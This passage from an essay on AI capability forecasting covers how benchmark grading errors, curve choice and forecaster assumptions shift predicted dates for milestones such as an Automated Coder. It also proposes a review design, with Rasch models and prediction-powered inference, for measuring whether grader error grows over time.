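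The present level is also uncertain. If the best models can already handle a 40-hour working week, as reported in November, both targets are 1.3 doublings closer than in the first table. That moves the forecast dates earlier by about 5 months at the faster pace and 9 months at the slower one.

### If the gap is growing

Level errors look cheap only if k stays constant. If k is growing, the true doubling time is

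1 ÷ (1 ÷ measured doubling time − 1 ÷ doubling time of k)

Suppose the measured horizon doubles every 3.6 months and k doubles every year, roughly the rate that OpenAI's internal results implied at 50% success. The true horizon then doubles every 5.1 months. If k is 7 today, the waits are as follows.

| Target | No overstatement | k stays at 7 | k starts at 7 and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
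| A working month | 12 months | 22 months | 32 months |
| A working year | 25 months | 35 months | 50 months |

The delay is 10 months in both rows if k is constant. If k grows, the delay is 20 months in one row and 25 in the other, and it would be longer still for more distant targets. This is why Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more to a forecast than his estimate of its present size.

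k depends partly on what the forecaster counts as success. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days. Going from a working day to a working year takes eight doublings, or 29 months at the faster pace. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every measurement and still give dates more than two years apart because one requires higher reliability.

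### Percentage scores near a ceiling

If scores rise along a straight line, overstating them all by the same amount makes the forecast date too early by that amount divided by the yearly gain. For example, if a benchmark adds 5 points to every score and scores rise by 20 points a year, the true score reaches any given value three months later than the observed one.

But scores can't follow a straight line to 100%. Suppose instead that the odds of success double every six months, so that the score rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The same 5-point error then shifts the forecast date by more time as scores rise.

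| Observed score | True score | Time until the true score catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 2 months |
| 85% | 80% | 3 months |
| 95% | 90% | 6 months |
| 99% | 94% | 16 months |

Near the top, each point takes longer to gain, so a small error in level turns into a large error in the date.

Some targets also become impossible to reach on the observed scale. With a constant acceptance share of one half, a merge rate of 60% has no forecast date because it would require a test score of 120%. Faulty tests cause the opposite problem. If they cap the score at about 84%, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests, the score will never reach 90%, even if models can soon do 90% of the work.

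### Does the doubling time stay the same?

The formulas for time horizons assume a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the four curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fit METR's results about equally well and give very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month and one of 125 years. The brackets give 95% ranges.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
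| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law, faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The exponential and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for the nearer target and 31 months for the distant one. Each range assumes its own curve is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use.

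The post's results can also be used to test the claim that level errors change a forecast date only slightly. The post argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hardest ones pull the success rate down. It says that correcting for this moves forecasts by no more than about a year. But in its own results for the one-month target, the correction delays the forecast date by 11 months with the quadratic curve, 14 with the power law and 20 with the exponential.

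For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post estimates an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. The first is 26 times the second, a difference of 4.7 doublings. With the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, the delay formula gives about 20 months. The delay is shorter on the other two curves because their later doublings take less time.

Researchers disagree about the size of the correction. A METR researcher replied that METR's method already accounts for most of the variation in difficulty. For the newest model he compared, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the post's estimates were 110 minutes for average tasks and about 5 minutes for random ones. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's.

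### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of AI 2027, thinks the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. He argues that it would be strange for an AI to reliably do any task that takes a professional 10 years but need four more doublings to do one that takes 160 years. In 2025 he suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before.

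If each doubling takes r times as long as the last, n doublings take

wait = first doubling time × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

Starting from 16 hours, with 3.6 months for the first doubling, the waits are as follows.

| Each doubling takes | A working month | A working year | Any length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | 12 months | 25 months | Never |
| 10% less time | 11 months | 19 months | 36 months |
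| 20% less time | 10 months | 14 months | 18 months |

Making each doubling 20% shorter than the last, rather than 10%, hardly changes the date for the nearest target, but it halves the wait for an unlimited horizon. Level errors matter less on these curves than they do with a constant doubling time. With doublings that shorten by 10%, a sevenfold overstatement delays the date for a working-year horizon by about 4 months instead of 10, and it doesn't delay the date for an unlimited horizon.

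Thomas Kwa of METR basically agreed with Kokotajlo's argument. METR didn't base a forecast on it because the data don't determine how fast the doubling times should shorten.

The argument itself is also open to objection, because METR measures a task by how long successful people take. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but nearly everyone else who tried would never have succeeded, so calling it a seven-year task greatly understates its difficulty. On that measure, an AI could equal the best humans while its time horizon was still finite. Kokotajlo replied that the discussion had made him less confident in the conceptual argument, and that he put more weight on the intuition that extending the horizon from one hour to ten hours is harder than extending it from one year to ten years.

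### The case for a slowdown

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same data could show growth levelling off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. They estimate that growth peaked on 6 June 2025 and then began to slow. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

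That comparison favours the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose their curve to fit the horizons themselves, while METR chose its line to fit the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, the newest models dominate the result, because GPT-2's entire horizon of two seconds is negligible next to an error of a few minutes for GPT-5.

Results from newer models have since contradicted the simple S-curve. A curve of this kind grows fastest at half its maximum. The best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so the maximum should be around four hours. Even the lower bound of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 5 hours when the model was released in February 2026.

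Ge and colleagues also offer a more flexible explanation. They treat an AI model's capability as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. In their fit, growth in basic ability peaked in November 2024, and growth in reasoning would peak in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens. The week-long horizons reported in November are evidence against an early plateau, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

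The general argument doesn't depend on those dates. If several technologies multiply one another's effects and each eventually levels off, total capability can look exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving. A forecaster can't tell from the past trend whether the next breakthrough will come in time to sustain it. Ge and colleagues say that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and that they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

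### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early part of each data series and checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

The three measures that showed acceleration were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Its results are better evidence that progress sped up than for any particular forecast date.

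The fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. The measure also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

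The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A forecast about research judgement might therefore need a longer doubling time than one about fixing bugs, but nobody has measured how much longer.

Forecasters can also mistake a one-off jump, like the one that came with reasoning models, for a faster trend. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months for two years, and a new training method adds two extra doublings at once. A line from the first model to the last shows six doublings in 24 months, or one every four months. Without another jump, the horizon would take 20 months to grow from 16 hours to a working month, but extending the line gives 14 months.

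### One forecast and its revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes the assumptions behind its forecasts, so readers can see how each one affects the date. Its forecasters have mostly predicted when companies will have an Automated Coder. They define this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Until August 2026, their model calculated this date from METR's horizons, using the current doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder would need.

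The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forward by more than a year.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time | 5.5 months, cut to 4 | 5.5 months, cut to 4.5 |
| Median date for an Automated Coder | Late 2029, moved to mid-2028 | Early 2032, moved to mid-2030 |

They shortened the doubling times because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued it, and they had analysed the earlier data further. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

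Under the simple formula, if the best models had an 80% horizon of two hours and a doubling time of 5.5 months, they would reach a three-year horizon in about 64 months. Cutting the doubling time to 4 months would shorten this by about 17 months, and then cutting the required horizon to one year would shorten it by about 6 more. The change in trend matters nearly three times as much as the change in target in this calculation, though the real model is more complicated.

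A forecaster can use the same formula to account for any gap between benchmark tasks and real work by adjusting the required horizon. Dividing the present horizon by 12 has the same effect as multiplying the required horizon by 12. A forecaster who thinks an Automated Coder must handle month-long tasks in real work, and that benchmarks overstate horizons twelvefold, should therefore require a benchmark horizon of one year. This works only if the gap is still twelvefold when models reach that horizon.

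The group also checks its forecasts against AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Its start would slip by less than a year and its end by about a year and a half, because an error in pace accumulates. They later revised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

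### From horizons to productivity

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) no longer relies only on time horizons. It explains that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. Uncertainty about the required horizon can by itself outweigh any likely grading error. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 years adds seven doublings, or 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

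They added two other ways of setting the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. They give uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1:

wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Changing one number at a time gives these waits.

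| Assumptions | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 33 months |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 months |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months | 15 months |

The required uplift matters much less than the required horizon did, but the present level matters a lot. The 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study of developers, which METR thought was biased downwards. The 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The two dates are 20 months apart.

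Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. According to the update, this wouldn't explain the rapid growth in reported uplift unless the exaggeration had grown considerably. Growing exaggeration would distort the trend, but here constant exaggeration would too. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold. If staff had overstated uplift by 0.2 both times, the true rise would be from 1.05 to 3.8, and uplift minus 1 would have grown 56-fold. The trend depends heavily on the small early figure, which is also the hardest to measure.

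Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave him nearly the same date even though he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The update admits that its authors may still have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Lifland and Brendan Halstead adjusted the model's output to allow for mistakes in the model. Halstead lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

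### The November revision

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. This milestone differs from the Automated Coder, so the new date can't be compared directly with the April medians.

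The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Among the model's simulations that matched this figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later among those that also showed a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The present speed-up was the same in both sets, but the May figure implied that it had been growing more slowly than in the first set. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

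The new forecast therefore depends heavily on one estimate, for which METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible. Lifland and colleagues published the forecast quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They think modelling errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusion, but they hadn't been able to explain why their August model was so far off.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He writes that past measurements are noisy and that a small difference in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically.

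## How could an evaluation measure both the level and the trend?

An evaluation could measure both the level and the trend by having the same experts review a random sample of attempts from every model, old and new, over the same few weeks. METR's maintainer study came fairly close. It fell short mainly because it covered only five models and 15 months, and included few reviews of attempts that had failed the tests.

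### The design

1. Collect attempts from about ten models released over about three years, all on the same tasks and in the same scaffold. Otherwise a change in the tasks or the software can look like a change in the models.
2. Draw a random sample of each model's attempts, including those that failed the tests. Reviewing only the passes shows how much bad work the tests let through, but not how much good work they reject. METR had reviews of just 31 failing patches, too few to estimate a separate rate for each model, so its check applied one rate to all five.
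3. Give the attempts to the same reviewers in random order. If the reviewers become stricter or more tired as they go, this affects old and new models equally.
4. Hide who wrote each attempt and whether it passed the tests, since either fact could influence the reviewer. METR hid the author but told maintainers that the patches had passed. The only reviewer in Zheng and Hsu's study could see the automatic grades during the first stage of labelling.
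5. Mix in human-written work that experts have already accepted, and show some of it to the same reviewers again later. This measures how often they reject good work and whether their standards change.
6. Estimate the grader's false-positive rate and the share of good work it rejects separately for each model, and use them to correct that model's score. This removes errors that differ between models.
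7. Fit the trend line to the corrected scores. Repeat the whole calculation many times with randomly redrawn models, tasks and reviews, so that the interval around the slope includes the uncertainty in the corrections.

The human-written work is important for measuring the trend. Suppose a grader makes no mistakes, but reviewers reject 30% of good work and never accept bad work. If 40 of an older model's 100 attempts are good, the grader passes all 40 and the reviewers accept 28. Of the 72 attempts they reject, the grader passed 12, so its false-positive rate appears to be 17%. If 70 of a newer model's 100 attempts are good, the same calculation gives 41%. The grader seems to have become much more lenient, although neither it nor the reviewers have changed.

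The 2026 paper *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes the general problem that error rates estimated this way measure agreement with the reviewer, not with the truth. In the example, the human-written work would show that reviewers accept only 70% of good work. Dividing the reviewers' acceptance rates by 0.7 gives the true scores of 40% and 70%.

When another model comes out a year later, researchers need to mix its attempts with some of the old attempts and the same human-written work before sending them to reviewers, because the reviewers or their standards may have changed. They can then add the new model to the chart.

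### Why can't a correction from old models be reused?

Newer models can fail in ways that the grader is worse at detecting, so a correction based on measuring the grader's errors once may not hold for later models. Reusing that correction would, however, take much less work than measuring the errors again for each model.

METR's results suggest that a correction measured on one model could be badly wrong for another. If maintainers accepted 39% of each model's passing patches, the tests passed about 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unacceptable attempts and 54% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The table shows the effect of using the older model's 22% to correct both scores.

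| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 32% | 66% | 35 points |
| Corrected with the older model's error rate | 12% | 57% | 45 points |
| Share maintainers would merge | 12% | 26% | 14 points |

The correction works perfectly for the older model and makes the trend worse than no correction at all.

Checking that the grader's error rates look similar for both models isn't always enough. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics, where Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate and the data were consistent with the AI grader judging both models equally well. Yet applying the same correction to both put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 15.6 points. A method that used separate human marks for each model put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included its true 0.3-point lead.

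*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the ratio between human and AI scores stayed stable on most of its measures across the modes it tested, so a simple correction could work. The paper still recommends setting a separate correction for each measure and subject area, and its results don't show whether the ratio stays stable across generations of models.

A grader also has to measure how much better one piece of work is than another, as well as which is better. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) looked at AI models that tidy up code recovered from finished programs. An AI judge and a human reviewer largely agreed that the tidied code was better, but the judge's scores implied an improvement 2.8 times as large as the reviewer's did. With only one reviewer and 20 pairs, it isn't clear whether the judge or the reviewer was wrong.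 A disagreement like this would matter a lot when estimating the rate of improvement.

### How many reviews would it take?

Suppose the difference in trend between the tests and the reviewers is truly 10 points a year, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The standard error of the slope then has to be no more than

10 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 3.6 points a year

METR's 95 attempts per model gave a standard error of 5.5, so the same five models would need

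95 × (5.5 ÷ 3.57)² ≈ 225 attempts each

With ten models released at even intervals over three years, the sum of the squared distances from the average release date is about nine times as large, so each model needs only a ninth as many reviews, or about 25.

Both numbers rest on the assumption that every model's gap would lie exactly on a straight line if there were no chance error. GPT-5's result suggests that models also have about 6 points of scatter around the line that more reviews can't remove.

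| Design | Reviewed attempts per model, no scatter | Reviewed attempts per model, 6 points of scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Five models over 15 months | 225 (1,125 in total) | No number is enough |
| Ten models over three years | 25 (250 in total) | 55 (550 in total) |

With that much scatter, a study of five models would detect the difference only about one time in five, even with unlimited reviews. A study of ten models over three years would need 550 reviews, not many more than the 343 (including those of golden patches) that METR's maintainers completed.

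The longer study would need tasks with a wide range of difficulty, because at the pace of METR's study, test scores would rise from 10% to 94% in three years. The totals also leave out the human-written work and any attempts that two people review.

### Separating strict reviewers from weak work

A large study needs several reviewers, and some will be stricter than others. Statisticians in educational testing have dealt with this for decades, because the same essay can get different marks from different examiners. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. For a simple decision to accept or reject, it says that

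log(odds of acceptance) = quality of the work − severity of the reviewer

Suppose a patch has a quality of 1. A strict reviewer with a severity of 1 has an even chance of accepting it, because quality minus severity is zero. A lenient reviewer with a severity of −1 has an 88% chance. For marks on a scale, the model also accounts for some criteria being harder to do well on and some marks being harder to reach.

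The statistical model estimates quality and severity together from all the reviews, but this works only if the reviewers' work overlaps. If one person reviews only the old AI models and another only the new ones, the data can't distinguish a stricter reviewer from weaker models. METR's study had a milder form of this problem because Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each. The trend was less affected, since each of them reviewed all five AI models.

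The adjustment can change which model looks best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the method to an older OpenAI dataset in which 15 people rated news summaries. On the unadjusted averages, T5 came first among the AI models. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually severe reviewers had rated one of the two. The researchers call this a proof of concept. The new ranking is tentative because they had to analyse each model separately, as they couldn't estimate a version that included all of them.

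Zhang and Esposito's study of an AI job interviewer used a simpler version of the same idea. Adjusting for the reviewer's identity revealed an upward trend that was not visible in the unadjusted scores. The date of an interview explained only 1.4% of the variation in its score, while the date and the reviewer together explained 16.2%.

A single number for reviewer severity wasn't enough, though. The stricter reviewer scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on delays but only 0.13 lower on the structure of the conversation. The overall gap between the two main reviewers also varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches they shared, which is more than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito therefore checked the trend using only the reviewer who had scored every batch, and found 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the adjusted figure of 0.102.

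They recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual statistical models assume a reviewer's severity stays the same during an assessment, which may not be true. Reviewing outputs in random order keeps changes in severity from being mistaken for a trend in the AI models.

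### Combining a few human marks with many automatic ones

Tests can mark every attempt, while experts can review only a few. Using the human marks alone gives a noisy estimate, and using the automatic marks alone gives a biased one, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. Prediction-powered inference combines them:

estimate = reviewers' acceptance rate + λ × (pass rate on all attempts − pass rate on reviewed attempts)

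The bracket corrects for chance differences between the reviewed sample and the full set of attempts. Suppose reviewers accept 23% of the attempts they see, and the tests passed 62% of those attempts but only 58% of all the model's attempts. The sample was slightly too favourable, so if λ is 0.4, the estimate falls by 1.6 points, to 21.4%.

The number λ sets how much weight the automatic marks get. The original method uses λ = 1, while a later version, PPI++, uses the value that makes the estimate most precise. If the reviewed attempts are a random sample of the same model's work, neither version requires the grader's errors to be constant.

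How many reviews this saves depends on how closely the grader agrees with the reviewers. SWE-bench's tests are too loosely related to maintainers' decisions to replace many reviews. METR's average scores, 58% from the tests and 23% from maintainers, imply that the best λ is about 0.4, assuming that the tests never fail good work. With that λ and plenty of automatic marks, researchers would need about a fifth fewer reviews to estimate a merge rate as well as they could without the tests. With λ = 1, they would need nearly 30% more reviews than without the tests.

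*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applies this approach to chatbots. The platform LMArena ranks them by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge the same comparisons, and it agreed with the human choice 68% of the time. They then trained a program to predict from the text when GPT-5.2 would agree with the human choice, because poor automatic labels can add more noise than information.

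Researchers also can't send reviewers only the attempts that look suspicious and then treat the results as typical. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that earlier results don't influence which items people review next, though newer versions can allow for that influence.

### Reviewers, retired models and AI style

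The most obvious obstacle is the amount of expert time required. If a review takes 20 minutes, 550 reviews take about 180 hours, and only people who know a project well can judge what its maintainers would accept. METR's four maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

Another difficulty is that companies withdraw old models. METR didn't re-run models from before 2023 on its revised tasks, and says it therefore can't directly compare growth rates on the old and new suites over the whole period. It also warns that it may skip some new models because its capacity is limited.

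If evaluators save each model's complete output when the model is released, experts can judge it years later by the same standard as the newest model's output, even if the old model no longer runs. But saved output can't show how an old model would have done on new tasks or in a better scaffold. A benchmark meant to last three years therefore needs hard tasks from the start, even if the first models fail them all.

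Even when the author is hidden, reviewers may recognise AI-written code. If reviewers distrust AI and newer models' code is harder to recognise, this would distort the trend, because some of the apparent improvement would come from reviewers recognising the code less often. Researchers could run every patch through the same formatting program, but that would also remove some of the faults that reviewers are supposed to notice. It would be better to ask reviewers, after each decision, whether they think a person or an AI wrote the patch. If they accept similar AI patches more often when they think a person wrote them, the scores are probably somewhat biased.

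### What should a report say if it has established only the level?

It should give the trend estimate with its interval and say plainly that the study can't determine whether the error is growing. For METR's study, the statement might be:

On these 95 issues, the tests overstated the adjusted merge rate by 24 points on average (95% confidence interval 19 to 29). We don't know whether this overstatement is growing. We estimate that it grows by 9.6 points a year, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 1 point a year to a rise of 20. The range is wider if we allow for the possibility that other models would have given different results.

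The report should also state the smallest difference in trend that the study had a good chance of detecting. For METR, this was about 15 points a year, so failing to detect a difference of 5 or 10 points a year would be only weak evidence that the trends were the same.

Fiedler's checklist for AI graders adds several items that apply to any automated grader. Reports should state whether the scores are corrected, whether each model had its own correction, and which sources of random variation the intervals include. They should also give the grader's error rates with intervals, and make weaker claims when those rates are uncertain or differ between models. Publishing four counts for each model (passed and accepted, passed and rejected, failed and accepted, failed and rejected) would let readers check most of this.

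*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly argues for explicit statistical models of benchmark results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST is concerned that evaluations often rely on unstated assumptions and confuse different measures of performance. One such assumption is that grading error stays constant. A forecaster who uses METR's 24 points to correct future test scores makes this assumption, and a report that has established only the level should warn against using its results that way.
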